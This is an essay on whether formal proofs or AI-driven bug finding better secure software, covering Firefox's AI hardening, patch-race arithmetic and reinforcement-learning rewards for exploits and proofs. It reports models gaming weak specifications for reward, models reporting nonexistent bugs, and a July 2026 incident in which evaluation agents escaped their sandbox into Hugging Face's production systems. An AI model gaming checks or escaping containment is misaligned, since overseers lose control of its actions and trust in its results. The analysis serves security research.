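Ten AI agents wrote lean-zip and its proofs. One of the main theorems is that compressing any data smaller than one gigabyte and then decompressing it gives back the original. The experimenter removed the theorems and documentation so that Claude, the AI agent searching for bugs, wouldn't learn about the proofs and give up early. Over a weekend, Claude ran 16 fuzzers in parallel on the remaining code for about 19 hours, completing nearly 106 million executions.

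The fuzzers found no memory errors in the verified code. They did find four inputs that crashed the program and one memory vulnerability, the buffer overflow in Lean's runtime. When a program requested an extremely large amount of memory, the runtime could reserve far too little. Every version of Lean 4 up to then had the flaw, and a fix was pending when the post appeared.

An attacker could trigger the overflow through the other flaw, the unchecked size in lean-zip's archive reader. The reader passed that size to the runtime, so a malicious archive of 156 bytes was enough to cause the overflow. If the reader had compared the size with the actual length of the file, it would have blocked this attack despite the bug in the runtime.

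Breaking a verified program costs as much as finding and exploiting a flaw in its trusted base, rather than an infinite amount. If that cost is $5,000, verifying the company's file server raises the attacker's cost from $2,000 to $5,000, well short of the $20,000 in the table. Breaking three verified browser layers that all depend on the same flawed runtime might also cost only $5,000, because one flaw could let an attacker through all three.

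We can't determine t for Lean from the experiment, because the experimenter stopped after finding the flaw. A weekend of an AI agent's time is cheap, but an exploit that takes control of a program could require much more work.

Confinement would limit the damage in a case like this one. An archive tool is a typical edge program, and it needs access only to the archive and the folder it extracts to. An attacker who took it over inside a good sandbox would get only those files. The same overflow in a core could expose everything the core protects.

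Developers of cores therefore have a strong reason to keep both the code and the trusted base small. The seL4 team shrank its trusted base by extending its proof to the binary. Buterin describes evm-asm, a project that aims to use processor instructions directly to write the part of Ethereum that executes programs, and to prove those instructions correct in Lean. Checking the proof would still rely on Lean's runtime, but the finished program would run without it.

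Unverified code can also end up inside a core. Buterin's essay cites libcrux, a partly verified cryptography library from Cryspen. In November 2025 the engineer Filippo Valsorda reported that one of its digital signature components produced different keys and signatures on different computers when given the same input. The bug was in a fallback routine for certain ARM processors, in a section whose proofs were unfinished. The routines in a library normally run without any boundary between them, so one faulty routine can spoil the output of verified ones.

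Cryspen has since started revising its documentation to state more precisely what its proofs cover. Bhargavan (2026), in *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, warns developers against simplifying such claims to reach a larger audience. People who build a core from such libraries need to know which routines have finished proofs, and on which processors. Otherwise they may treat a component as impossible to break when it is the weakest part of the system.

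## Could defenders win by finding and patching bugs, without proofs?

Buterin expects most software to stay outside the verified cores, and its owners need protection now. They could run the same AI bug finders as attackers, but earlier, and patch the bugs until attackers can find none. If that worked, proofs would matter much less.

In his April 2026 essay *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*, Bruce Schneier argues that AI bug finding helps defenders more than attackers, because a defender who finds a flaw can patch it, which denies it to attackers forever. He expects AI to eliminate the obvious flaws first, leaving subtle ones that take more computing power to find. But he lists several unknowns, including how plentiful flaws are and how quickly AI can produce reliable patches. He is less confident about AI's ability to patch flaws than to find them, because patching often requires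 testing and understanding the whole program.

### Mozilla's attempt on Firefox

Mozilla has made the best-documented attempt to find and fix bugs until none are left. In February 2026 its engineers began searching the Firefox browser with AI models from Anthropic, and their work with Claude Opus 4.6 resulted in 22 security fixes. They then got early access to a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview. Firefox 150, released in April, fixed 271 vulnerabilities that the model had found.

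Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* (2026), by Firefox's chief technology officer, Bobby Holley, concludes that the defects are finite and that defenders can finally find them all. Holley argues that while human experts can find bugs that machines can't, an attacker can spend months of expert work on a single bug, but no defender can give the whole browser the same scrutiny. Once machines can find everything that experts can, finding a bug no longer takes months of expert work, and the attacker loses that advantage.

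Holley saw no kind of bug that people could find but Mythos Preview couldn't. He also saw none that an elite human researcher couldn't have found, and he doubts that future models will discover flaws beyond human understanding, because people designed Firefox in modules so that they could reason about it. One model's work on one program is weak evidence for that prediction. Holley also acknowledges that code written with AI could become too complex for people to follow, and that its bugs might then become too complex for the available tools to find.

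Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) describes running many copies of the model in parallel. Each copy searched one file and had to back up any suspected bug with a test that reproduced it. This filtered out the false alarms that had made earlier AI reports impractical to use. Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 bugs as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. A high rating means that normal behaviour, such as visiting a web page, could trigger the bug. Some of the bugs in the wider effort were very old, including one that had been in the browser for 20 years.

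Mozilla's engineers rate bugs by their symptoms, such as a read outside a buffer, and assume that someone could exploit them with enough effort, so a high rating doesn't mean that Mozilla had a working exploit.

Fixing the bugs took far more people than finding them. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April, compared with 20 to 30 a month in 2025, and more than 100 people contributed code to the effort. By November the Firefox team was spending 27% of its engineering time on vulnerabilities, up from about 10% a year earlier, according to the Taiwanese news report *AI抓漏量暴增 Firefox團隊近三成精力疲於修補漏洞* (何, 2026).

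In May, Mozilla said it had not run out of bugs to find. Firefox 159, released in October, still had 167 security fixes, according to TecStudio's *Firefox 159 corrige 167 falhas de segurança descobertas com IA da OpenAI* (2026). These numbers don't clearly show whether the bugs are running out, because Mozilla kept changing both the code and the models it used to search it. It also changed its counting and now publishes a separate advisory for each memory-safety bug it finds internally, instead of grouping them, according to Braun and Kerschbaumer's *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* (2026). A better test would be to run one model repeatedly on one version of the code and see whether it stops finding new bugs, but none of these figures comes from such a test.

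### How thorough does the defender have to be?

Suppose a program has 100 flaws. An attacker finds each one with probability 0.3, and the defender finds and patches each one with probability 0.95, independently of the attacker. The attacker can use a flaw only if the defender missed it, which has probability 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.015. So the attacker expects 100 × 0.015 = 1.5 usable flaws, and has none at all with probability

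(1 − 0.015)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 22%.

If the defender finds each flaw with probability 0.99, the attacker expects 0.3 usable flaws and has none with probability 74%. The last few percentage points of coverage therefore matter much more than the first ninety. The total number of flaws matters too:

| Flaws in the program | Chance the defender finds each | Usable flaws the attacker expects | Chance the attacker has none |
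|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 95% | 0.15 | 86% |
| 100 | 95% | 1.5 | 22% |
| 100 | 99% | 0.3 | 74% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 3 | 5% |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 0.3 | 74% |

Galois' case against relying on patches rests on this arithmetic. If security becomes a contest over who has the strongest bug-finding model, Galois expects defenders to lose, because they have to find every flaw. An attacker would probably still get in even if a defender found 95 flaws out of 100, which would be extraordinary by 2025 standards.

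However, an attacker often needs more than one bug to get through a browser's layers of defence. Suppose that 50 of the 100 flaws let an attacker run code in the process that displays the page, and the other 50 let an attacker escape the sandbox. If the defender finds 95% of the flaws, the attacker has a usable flaw of a given kind 53% of the time. But the attacker needs one of each kind, and so fails 72% of the time, compared with 22% when any one flaw is enough. If the defender finds 99%, the attacker fails 98% of the time. Finding and patching bugs therefore works much better for software with layered defences, even though no layer is perfect.

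### Few flaws or many?

Depletion also depends on how often two searchers find the same flaw, which is less likely the more flaws a program has. Suppose a defender patches 100 flaws, and every flaw is equally easy to find. If the program started with 200 flaws, there is a 50% chance that the defender has already patched the flaw an attacker would have found. If it started with 100,000, the chance is only 0.1%, so the patches have made almost no difference.

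An article published by the Belfer Center describes the dense case as a race between offence and defence to find randomly distributed vulnerabilities. There are so many that the defence is unlikely to find and patch each one before the offence exploits it. According to the article, well-run organisations can partly make up for this, for example by checking for common errors before they release a system.

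Capture-recapture, a method ecologists use to count fish, can estimate how many flaws exist from the overlap between two searches. If one search finds 100 flaws, another finds 50, and 25 appear in both, the estimate is 100 × 50 / 25 = 200. If only one appeared in both, the estimate would be 5,000. The method assumes the searches are independent, which is even harder to achieve when everyone uses similar models.

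Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for finding vulnerabilities in widely used software with Mythos Preview, provides weak evidence that vulnerabilities are dense. About five months after it started, VulnCheck examined the 2,736 findings in the project's public ledger and found only two marked as duplicates. The low count could mean that many flaws exist and few searchers are finding the same ones. But Anthropic may also remove known bugs before they reach the ledger, and maintainers can't mark a report as a duplicate until they've read it.

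### When both sides search harder

AI increases how much both attackers and defenders search for bugs. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) modelled the effect of increased investment by both sides in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* In their simple model of attacks through undiscovered software flaws, growing investment favours the attacker while investment is low and the defender once it is high enough.

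A simplified calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose each side independently finds the same share s of 100 flaws, and the attacker can use only those the defender missed. The attacker then expects to have 100 × s × (1 − s) usable flaws, which is 9 when both sides find 10%, 25 when both find 50%, 9 when both find 90%, and about 1 when both find 99%. At first, extra effort by both sides gives the attacker more usable flaws because the defender misses almost everything the attacker finds. Once each side finds more than half the flaws, extra effort reduces that number, but the attacker still has several until both searches are almost complete.

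Different software can be on different sides of that peak. Firefox has a large security team and early access to the best models, so it may well be past the peak. Schneier points out that many internet-connected devices have no dedicated team to update them, and that some can't be patched at all. For those devices the defender's share stays at zero, and every improvement in search helps only attackers. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) warns that organisations that are slow to modernise could face far more attacks if AI can replace the scarce human labour attackers have needed.

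The calculation also assumes that the two sides improve together and that the defender patches each flaw immediately after finding it, but neither is guaranteed.

### What a failed search can't show

Livshits (2026), in *LLMs + Security = Trouble*, argues that a failed search is weak evidence that no flaw exists, because searches often miss flaws simply by not reaching them. The most important flaws tend to appear only after a long chain of unlikely conditions. Defenders also have to search everything on a fixed budget without disrupting live systems, while an attacker can focus on one target for as long as it takes. Livshits adds that code that withstands today's models may be vulnerable to next year's, and that an attacker may have a private model stronger than any the defender can use.

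The calculation with 100 flaws made this look easier than it is, because it assumed that the attacker's chance of finding a flaw didn't depend on whether the defender had missed it. Suppose the defender has patched 95 flaws and five remain. If those five are hard to find, an attacker with the same model might find each with probability 0.05, and would find 0.25 flaws on average instead of 1.5. But an attacker with a different model that happens to be good at finding those five, with probability 0.8 for each, would find four on average. Running the same model again would help the defender very little in that case, because the second run is likely to miss the same flaws.

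Firefox provides some evidence for this worry. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously undisclosed vulnerabilities in the browser after Mozilla's work with Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview might have found them too, since Mozilla had searched only selected parts of the code and some of the flaws may be recent. Still, the 271 fixes did not mean that Firefox was nearly free of vulnerabilities. The obvious remedy is to use several different models, as Mozilla now does.

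### Patches arrive late

Attackers can still exploit a flaw that a defender has found but not patched. By 22 May, about six weeks after Glasswing began, Anthropic had reported 1,596 vulnerabilities to 281 open-source projects and knew of 97 patches, or 6%, according to its own figures quoted in Openwall (2026). In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), Schneier wrote that something about the data seemed fishy and criticised Anthropic for withholding the details.

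The figure was low partly because maintainers were still well within the usual disclosure period. Anthropic explains that researchers conventionally wait 90 days before disclosing a new vulnerability publicly. A shortage of people also slowed maintainers down. Anthropic's report, as quoted by longform.social, says that several were severely short of capacity and that some asked it to send reports more slowly.

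Three to four months later, the situation had hardly improved. VulnCheck counted 202 fixes, against 2,096 vulnerabilities that Anthropic had reported but couldn't confirm as fixed, so about 9% were confirmed fixed. The true share may be higher, because maintainers sometimes fix a bug without announcing it. Anthropic also had more than 23,000 other findings that weren't in the ledger. Some of those will be false alarms or duplicates, so somebody has to check them before a maintainer can start on a patch.

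Most of the backlog probably consists of real bugs, though a year earlier it might have been mostly junk. Josh Aas, in ISRG's *Vulnerabilities and Best Practices in an LLM World* (2026), says that most AI-written reports to open-source projects in 2025 had a good chance of being worthless, while those in 2026 probably describe a real bug, although they often get its severity wrong. Aas doesn't claim to know whether attackers or defenders will gain overall.

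Publishing a patch creates a further problem, because the change to the code can reveal the flaw to anyone who reads it. The time between a fix becoming public and reaching users is called the patch gap. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes the research organisation Epoch AI's test of this risk with GLM 5.3, a model anyone can download. The model produced working exploits for all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October. In each case, visiting a web page was enough for the exploit to read a file from the visitor's computer. Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest took 12 hours.

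Setting up the experiments cost much more, over $100,000 in all. A similar amount spent on Google's Chrome produced no successful attack. The attacks on the latest Firefox versions also needed a second, unpublished flaw to get past the browser's other protections. Epoch reported that flaw, and Mozilla patched it in Firefox 159. The layers of protection made the attacker's job harder, but a freely available model still got through them after Mozilla had searched for flaws for eight months with some of the best models in the world.

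Firefox now ships updates every week. If a fix became public just after one release and an attacker needed two days to work out how to exploit the bug, users would be exposed for five days before they could install the update. Many would take longer to install it. Large organisations often test updates first, because a bad one can break their systems.

How quickly attackers move in practice is harder to establish. The Cloud Security Alliance says that attackers now exploit 28.3% of CVEs (publicly catalogued vulnerabilities) within 24 hours of disclosure. That is probably 28.3% of the CVEs known to have been exploited, which are a small minority of the catalogue. Even so, it means that attackers exploit many of these flaws before most organisations have had time to patch. In October 2025, Schneier, Heather Adkins and Gadi Evron had warned in *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity*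 that defenders could no longer count on having time to patch after a flaw became known.

Mozilla is trying to narrow the gap. *Патч Firefox теперь подсказывает хакерам, как ломать старые версии* (Antipov, 2026) reports that Mozilla now keeps some tests secret until the fix ships, since a test can show exactly how a bug works. It also plans to publish fixes for different layers of the browser at different times. An attacker who studied a fix to the page-display code would then have to find a sandbox flaw without a published fix to study. Mozilla hasn't said when it will start staggering fixes this way, and it doesn't want doing so to delay them.

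### When finding and fixing is enough

Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, set out exact conditions under which discovery and repair succeed. They model attacks on AI systems, such as prompts that make a chatbot misbehave, but the mathematics is general enough to be useful for ordinary software. They prove that the defender will eventually block every attack, with probability 1, if four things hold:

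1. The number of possible attacks is finite.
2. In every round of testing, each unblocked attack has at least some fixed chance ε of being found.
3. The defender repairs whatever it finds before the next round.
4. Later updates never undo an earlier repair.

In this model, the difficulty of finding the hardest attack matters far more than the number of attacks. If there are N attacks at the start and the hardest has a chance ε of being found in each round, the chance that any remain after t rounds is at most N(1 − ε)ᵗ. For 100 attacks and ε = 5%, the defender can be 99% sure of having blocked them all after 185 rounds. With 10,000 attacks, it takes 277 rounds. But if ε is 0.5%, even 100 attacks take about 1,840 rounds.

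That result makes dense software look easier to defend than it is, because the third condition is hard to meet. With 10,000 flaws and ε = 5%, the defender would find at least 500 in the first round, on average, and would have to repair them all before the second. The maintainers in Project Glasswing repair flaws far more slowly than that. The fourth condition also fails whenever a new version brings back an old bug.

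The first condition may be the hardest to meet for software that is still in development. If new attacks keep becoming possible, the defender can eventually block each one and still never have all of them blocked at the same time. Majumdar and Chavan are concerned with AI systems, where longer conversations make new attacks possible, but new features also make new attacks possible in a browser, and AI can now write new code very quickly.

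The defender doesn't necessarily have to block everything, however. The second half of the paper is a Stackelberg game, in which the defender commits to a level of protection and the attacker then decides how hard to search. Let m be the rate at which the defender finds and fixes a flaw before an attack, and μ the rate at which it ends a successful attack. The attacker gives up if

mμ ≥ vr/c,

where v is the value of a working exploit per unit of time, r is how productive the attacker's search is, and c is what the search costs. In the paper's basic example, m and μ are both 1 and the right-hand side is 4, so the attacker keeps searching and succeeds half the time. Doubling both m and μ would stop the attacks. If AI made the attacker's search ten times cheaper, the threshold would rise to 40, and the defender would have to make up a factor of ten just to stay level. These numbers are illustrative,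 and in some cases the cheapest choice for the defender is to accept some successful attacks. A better bug finder also raises m only if somebody ships the patches.

Defenders gain most from repairs that block a whole family of attacks. Suppose each round tests one of 100 attacks at random. Repairing all of them one at a time takes about 519 rounds on average. If the attacks fall into ten equal families and each repair blocks a whole family, it takes about 29. Before Mythos Preview arrived, researchers had repeatedly escaped Mozilla's sandbox by tampering with certain shared objects, and Mozilla responded by locking those objects by default instead of fixing each bug. Logs of the later AI search show many attempts to escape in the same way, all of which failed. A proof of memory safety is a more complete repair of the same kind, because it also covers attacks in the family that no search has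 found.

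## Which can AI learn faster, exploit finding or proof search?

How far defenders can rely on proofs depends partly on how quickly AI models get better at writing them compared with finding exploits. Models improve at both partly through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training makes the kinds of attempt that succeeded more likely. This works best with a verifiable reward, a training signal that a machine can check without human judgement, and both exploits and proofs have one.

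### How a model learns from a score

One round of training has four steps:

1. The trainer gives the model a problem, such as a theorem to prove or a program with a flaw in it.
2. The model makes several separate attempts.
3. An automatic check scores each attempt, usually 1 for success and 0 for failure.
4. The training algorithm compares each score with the group's average. It makes the steps in above-average attempts more likely in future, and the steps in below-average attempts less likely.

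In a common algorithm called GRPO, the strength of the adjustment for attempt i depends on

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / s,

where rᵢ is the attempt's score, r̄ is the group's average and s is the standard deviation of the group's scores. If one attempt in eight succeeds, the average is 0.125. The successful attempt gets a value of about +2.6 and each failure gets about −0.4. If all eight fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from that problem. The same happens if all eight succeed.

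If each attempt succeeds with probability p, a group of eight attempts contains both a success and a failure with probability 1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸. That is 99% when p is 50%, 8% when p is 1%, and 0.8% when p is 0.1%. So a model can learn almost nothing from a perfectly accurate reward unless the trainer has plenty of problems that the model can sometimes solve.

To train a model to find exploits, the trainer gives it a target program on an isolated computer and rewards any input that makes the program fail detectably. The simplest such failure is a crash, but a sanitizer, a tool that monitors a program's memory accesses, also catches illegal accesses that don't cause one. To train a model to write proofs, the trainer gives it a program and a specification and rewards any proof that a proof checker accepts.

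Language models often invent things, but Kleppmann argues that this does no harm when they write proofs, because the checker rejects any invalid step and the model has to try again. For this reason, he considers proof writing one of the best uses of language models. Exploit finding has a similar check, since an imaginary flaw won't crash a real program. In both cases, an invention wastes computing time but doesn't produce a false success. Kleppmann's argument doesn't extend to the specification, because a checker can't detect an invented requirement.

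### Is the attacker's signal cleaner?

In *The verification asymmetry*, Saghir argues that AI will improve faster at offence than at defence because offence has a clearer reward. An exploit either works or fails, and the model can find out immediately. When a defensive agent reads security alerts and reports no attack, it may be right, or it may have missed an intruder whom nobody will notice for months, so a trainer can't tell whether to reward the report.

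Saghir describes monitoring alerts well, but monitoring is a different task from proving. Saghir treats "no attack can succeed" as a claim nobody can check, and mentions formal proof only to say that it may not scale. Once a specification exists, a proof checker can settle this kind of claim, and its result is as clear a signal as a crash.

In self-play, an attacking agent and a defending agent train against each other. The trainer can score the defender because the attacker's actions are known, but Saghir objects that the defender learns to handle only the attacks that the attacker can generate. Training on proofs doesn't have this limit either, because a proof has to cover every input, including inputs that no attacking agent has tried.

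Proof rewards also have errors. An automated solver can run out of time on a true statement, and the model then gets 0 for a correct program. Some verification languages also let programmers assume a fact without proving it, so the trainer has to reject proofs that do this. But these engineering problems are fairly simple compared with finding out whether an intruder was ever on a network.

Attackers get clear feedback only for some flaws. In February 2026, Carlini, Lucas and colleagues at Anthropic described using Claude Opus 4.6 to search open-source software. They concentrated on memory corruption because crashes and sanitizers make it relatively easy to confirm. A crash still didn't show whether a bug was serious. Claude had to remove duplicates and rank the remaining crashes, and human researchers validated every vulnerability in the first batch.

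Logic bugs, in which software breaks implicit rules about how it should work, are harder to score. Suppose an online shop lets one customer open another customer's invoice. The server sends the page normally and nothing crashes. To detect this, an automatic check would need the rule that customers may see only their own invoices. That rule is a specification, and anyone proving the shop secure would need it too.

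Memory safety, by contrast, applies to nearly every program, so trainers can use it to reward both exploits and proofs without working out what each program is for. Exploit finding and proof search therefore have clean rewards for much the same kinds of problems. Saghir's argument doesn't imply that attackers have an advantage over proof writers, although it may well imply that they have one over people who monitor alerts.

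### Finding bugs that don't crash anything

Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2 December 2026) compared four ways of using language models to find logic bugs. An oracle here is an automatic test for whether something has gone wrong, such as a crash detector. The researchers tested the methods on past logic bugs and looked for undiscovered ones. The simplest methods worked best.

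That result is encouraging for people searching for logic bugs, who may not need elaborate tools to make up for the lack of a crash. It is less helpful for training a model. A person can check the few promising findings from a search, but reinforcement learning requires a verdict on every attempt, and there may be millions.

Models raise too many false alarms for a trainer to rely on their verdicts. *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It* (Mahon, 2026) had several models repeatedly look for bugs and fix them without any outside check. The models consistently reported bugs in programs that had none, and they damaged correct programs at a higher rate than they repaired faulty ones. They often cycled between adding and removing the same changes. Training on verdicts like these would teach a model to produce convincing bug reports.

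A better option is to have the model state a general rule that the code should follow, then have a program generate inputs that might break it. An earlier Anthropic project did this for Python code, using a method called property-based testing. Some logic bugs then show up as failed tests. But a failed test can also mean that the rule was wrong, and a weak rule lets bugs through. Anthropic's example for a sorting function checks only that each item in the output is no larger than the next, so a function that always returned an empty list would pass.

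### What happened when a model trained on proofs

Holes like that one matter much more in training, because the model gets rewarded for finding them. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, for example, Tan (2026) trained open-source models with GRPO to write programs in Dafny, a language in which programmers attach specifications to their code and an automated solver handles the routine logic. The tasks came from an existing set of programming problems, and Dafny's compiler and verifier scored the results.

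In the first experiments, the reward for verified programs rose from 2.2% to 58.1%. On closer inspection, Tan found that some of this increase came from specification hacking, in which the models wrote programs that the verifier correctly accepted as meeting a weak specification but that didn't solve the intended problem.

Tan then removed tasks with weak or exploitable specifications, and let the models read the verifier's feedback and try again within the same attempt. On the remaining tasks, training raised the pass rate from 9.7% to 31.1%. Because the two experiments used different tasks, comparing their results doesn't show how much of the first gain came from hacking. But the second result shows that reinforcement learning can make models considerably better at verified programming.

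A model that writes its own specification can cheat even more easily, by weakening the statement it has to prove. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) warn in *The proof is in the spec* that rewarding an agent for finished proofs gives it an incentive to do this.

Exploit training has the same problem in a milder form. A model rewarded for any crash could learn to produce trivial ones, such as making a program run out of memory. The trainer can require a stronger result, such as reading a secret file the program is supposed to protect. That is harder to fake, but the model will succeed less often, and it learns very little if it is almost never rewarded.

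### Most of an exploit search goes on confirming guesses

An exploit may give an immediate result once the model runs it, but reaching that point takes time. *Cheap to Hypothesize, Costly to Verify* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, September 2026) measured this in 300 runs in which the language model Qwen3.8-Flash searched open-source projects for vulnerabilities. Another AI agent labelled each step of a run as either forming a guess about a flaw or trying to confirm one.

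Confirming guesses took 73.8% of the agent's time, and confirming one took 11.1 times as much effort as forming one. An average run produced 32 guesses. The agent started to confirm 24 of them but gave up on 63% of those, so it finished checking only about nine. The other 23 or so were never confirmed or ruled out, and some of them may have been right.

These figures come from a single model, and a stronger one might discard bad guesses sooner. But the researchers also tested the idea experimentally on five models. They added harmless decoys to 33 projects. Each decoy looked like a known kind of vulnerability, but no input could reach the dangerous code because it required a mathematical condition that can never be met. With the same budget as before, the models found 38.7% to 60.4% fewer of the real vulnerabilities. They spent 30.6% to 51.5% of their output on the decoys.

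The decoys also show that an agent can't tell from failed exploit attempts whether a flaw is unreachable or the agent just hasn't found the right input. The defender has private information that proves the condition for reaching the flaw is impossible, but the agent would have to solve a hard mathematical problem to learn this.

Neither task has an advantage here, because a failed proof attempt is also ambiguous. The statement may be false, or the model may have failed to find a proof.

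### Credit for getting part of the way

When a run lasts for hours, a single score at the end gives very little information about which steps helped. Partial credit would speed up learning, as long as it rewards real progress.

A model can break a large theorem into smaller ones, called lemmas, and a proof checker can confirm each separately. Tan built a system for Lean that splits a proof into subgoals and repairs failed parts using the checker's error messages. With the same underlying model and no extra training, the pass rate on a pilot set rose from 46.2% with direct repair to 69.2% with the full system. Those percentages match 6 and 9 successes out of 13, so the pilot set may have had only 13 tasks. On VERINA, a larger benchmark, the method solved 7 of 42 tasks that the system had previously failed to solve.

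However, a model can prove any number of lemmas that don't help with the theorem, so a trainer who rewarded each accepted lemma would probably get a lot of easy ones. Tan's results were still weak on Dalek-Bench, a set of tasks from a real cryptography library, where a proof has to fit into a large existing project. Tan concludes that such tasks need better ways to judge progress.

Exploit searches also have intermediate stages. Fuzzers give credit to inputs that reach new code, and a crash is often a step towards a working exploit. *The Jagged Neurosymbolic Frontier* describes CODE-AUGUR, a system that extends partial credit to rules specific to a program. When its agent judges some code secure, it must write the conditions behind that judgement as assertions, which are checks that make the program fail visibly if a condition is false. A fuzzer then gives credit to inputs that come closer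 to breaking an assertion. On two benchmarks, CODE-AUGUR found 34% to 370% more bugs than the best existing tools.

CODE-AUGUR uses the credit to guide a search rather than to train a model, though the same credit could be used for training. Its assertions are also small specifications, so a prover could try to prove the ones the fuzzer fails to break.

### Where the practice problems come from

Attackers probably have the better supply of ready-made problems. Thomas Ptacek, a former vulnerability researcher quoted by Willison (2026), thinks bug finding may suit language models better than any other software engineering problem, partly because so many examples are public. Willison also quotes him describing exploit outcomes as "straightforwardly testable success/failure trials". Each published vulnerability gives a trainer a flawed program and usually a fixed version for comparison. Trainers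 can also insert flaws into working programs, as researchers have done for years to test bug finders.

The supply of training examples is uneven, though. Schneier (2026) notes in *Mythos and Cybersecurity* that models do best on software that resembles their training data. Widely used open-source projects have plenty of public code and past flaws to learn from, while factory controller software may have neither.

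Tan describes the body of verified code as orders of magnitude smaller than libraries of mathematical proofs such as Lean's Mathlib, which has hundreds of thousands of theorems. This shortage seriously limits models that learn by imitating finished proofs. It matters less for reinforcement learning, which needs problems with reliable checks but doesn't need worked solutions. A trainer could turn any C program into a training problem by asking for a proof that it is memory-safe.

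Existing tests are another source of training problems, because a test of particular inputs can often be generalised into a statement about all inputs. Anthropic describes part of its work on the 123 libraries as turning tests into proofs. If that can be automated reliably, almost every well-maintained project could supply training problems.

Exploit and proof problems can also come from the same program. A trainer who doesn't know whether any input breaks a given rule could set two tasks, finding such an input and proving that none exists, and reward whichever succeeds. A verified counterexample would become a useful exploit-finding problem, and a finished proof would show that searching that program for such an input is a waste of time.

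### The price of one attempt

Checking a short proof takes little compute, and a model can submit a very large number. Tan reports that Goedel-Prover, an open-source theorem-proving system, tried up to 25,600 candidate proofs for its hardest problems. Proofs about whole programs are slower to generate and check, but the checker needs only files and returns the same result each time.

The resources needed for an exploit attempt depend on the target. A fuzzer can run a small library thousands of times a second, but a browser takes far more work to build, start and monitor. In its Firefox experiments, Epoch AI spent far more on setup than on any single successful attack. Someone training a model could spread the setup cost over many attempts, but would also need many different targets to keep the model from just learning the quirks of one.

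Exploit attempts also have to be contained. Zhang and colleagues describe a July 2026 incident in which agents in an internal evaluation exploited an unknown flaw, escaped their sandbox and reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. More capable models need stronger isolation, which makes each trial more expensive. Proof training is easier to contain because the task doesn't involve attacking anything.

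### Skills learned elsewhere

A model doesn't have to learn either skill from scratch. Someone who understands a program well enough to repair it also understands much of what they would need to break it, and the same seems true of language models. According to Tan, Claude Mythos Preview received no explicit security training, and its ability to find vulnerabilities came from improvements in understanding code, reasoning step by step and using tools.

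Carlini and colleagues describe a flaw that the earlier Opus 4.6 found in a library for GIF images. The library assumed that compressed data would always be smaller than the original. To see when this assumption fails, the model had to understand the compression algorithm. Tests could have run every line and branch of the library without exposing the flaw. Opus 4.6 found more than 500 validated high-severity vulnerabilities in the search, without special instructions or custom tools.

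Proof search gets similar help from mathematics. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2024, and Harmonic's Aristotle reached gold-medal standard in 2025. Both wrote proofs that a computer could check. Developers can train models on software proofs in the same way, with Lean accepting or rejecting each attempt. A model that has learned to choose useful lemmas in mathematics should also be able to choose them when proving things about programs.

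Skill at competition mathematics transfers only partially to software verification. A competition problem comes with a precise statement and often has a short, ingenious solution. A software proof may need thousands of routine steps and well-chosen invariants, and often someone also has to develop the specification alongside the program. For these reasons, Tan treats the move from mathematics to verified software as a separate, difficult problem. Coding skill is probably closer to exploit finding than mathematical skill is to software verification, which gives attackers some advantage.

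Coding skill helps with proofs as well as exploits, since finding the right invariant for a loop requires understanding the loop. Better mathematical reasoning also helps an attacker work out which inputs reach a flaw. Both tasks benefit when models get better at long projects, using error messages and abandoning bad ideas. General progress therefore improves both exploit finding and proof search, even if a company intends to improve only one.

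### How to tell which is improving faster

The cost of one success on a fixed set of tasks is a fairer measure of progress than success rates on separate benchmarks. Those rates can't settle which skill AI learns faster, because a rise from 10% to 30% may be easy on one set of problems and very hard on another. Suppose that, over a year, the cost of a working exploit falls from $1,000 to $100, while the cost of a proof about the same software falls from $100,000 to $1,000. Proof search would have improved faster, with a 100-fold drop in cost compared with a 10-fold drop for exploits, but a proof would still cost ten times as much as an exploit.

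The trend would have to hold across several generations of models, on programs they hadn't seen in training. Human reviewers would need to check the specifications, and the exploits would have to achieve a stated harmful result rather than just crash the program. Otherwise an apparent gain in exploit finding could come from memorised flaws, and an apparent gain in proof search could come from weak specifications.

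That comparison would show which skill is improving faster overall, but not which one a model learns faster from practice. To measure the second, researchers could train two copies of one model with the same amount of reinforcement learning, one on exploits and the other on proofs, and then test both copies on both tasks with new programs. If each copy improved mainly at its own task, the gains would show which skill the model learns faster with the same amount of computing. If both copies improved about equally at both tasks, companies would find it hard to build better provers without also building better attackers.

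## How fast has AI improved at finding and exploiting bugs?

In November 2024, Google announced that an AI agent had found one exploitable flaw in a widely used program. Two years later, a general-purpose model broke into a hardened test network in all 12 of its attempts, at a median cost of $168. Models received very different amounts of help in the tests in between, so their scores don't form a single trend. The results suggest, however, that the biggest gain in 2026 was in turning flaws into working exploits.

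### The first finds, 2024 and 2025

Google's agent, Big Sleep, found a flaw in SQLite, a database engine built into most phones and browsers. Researchers had shown it recent changes to the code and asked it to look for related mistakes. SQLite's developers fixed the flaw the day they heard about it, before it reached an official release. Google then fuzzed the same code for 150 CPU-hours without finding the flaw. This was a single success, so we can't tell from it how often such an agent would succeed.

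In DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, AI systems had to work without human help to find and patch flaws that the organisers had planted in real open-source programs. The systems combined language models with fuzzers and other conventional tools. DARPA reported that the seven teams in the August 2025 final found 54 of the planted flaws, more than three-quarters of the total, and patched 43. In the semifinal a year earlier, the systems had found 37%. The average cost in the final was about $152 per task. The finalists also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted. This suggests that the systems can find more than planted flaws, which may not resemble the mistakes programmers make by accident.

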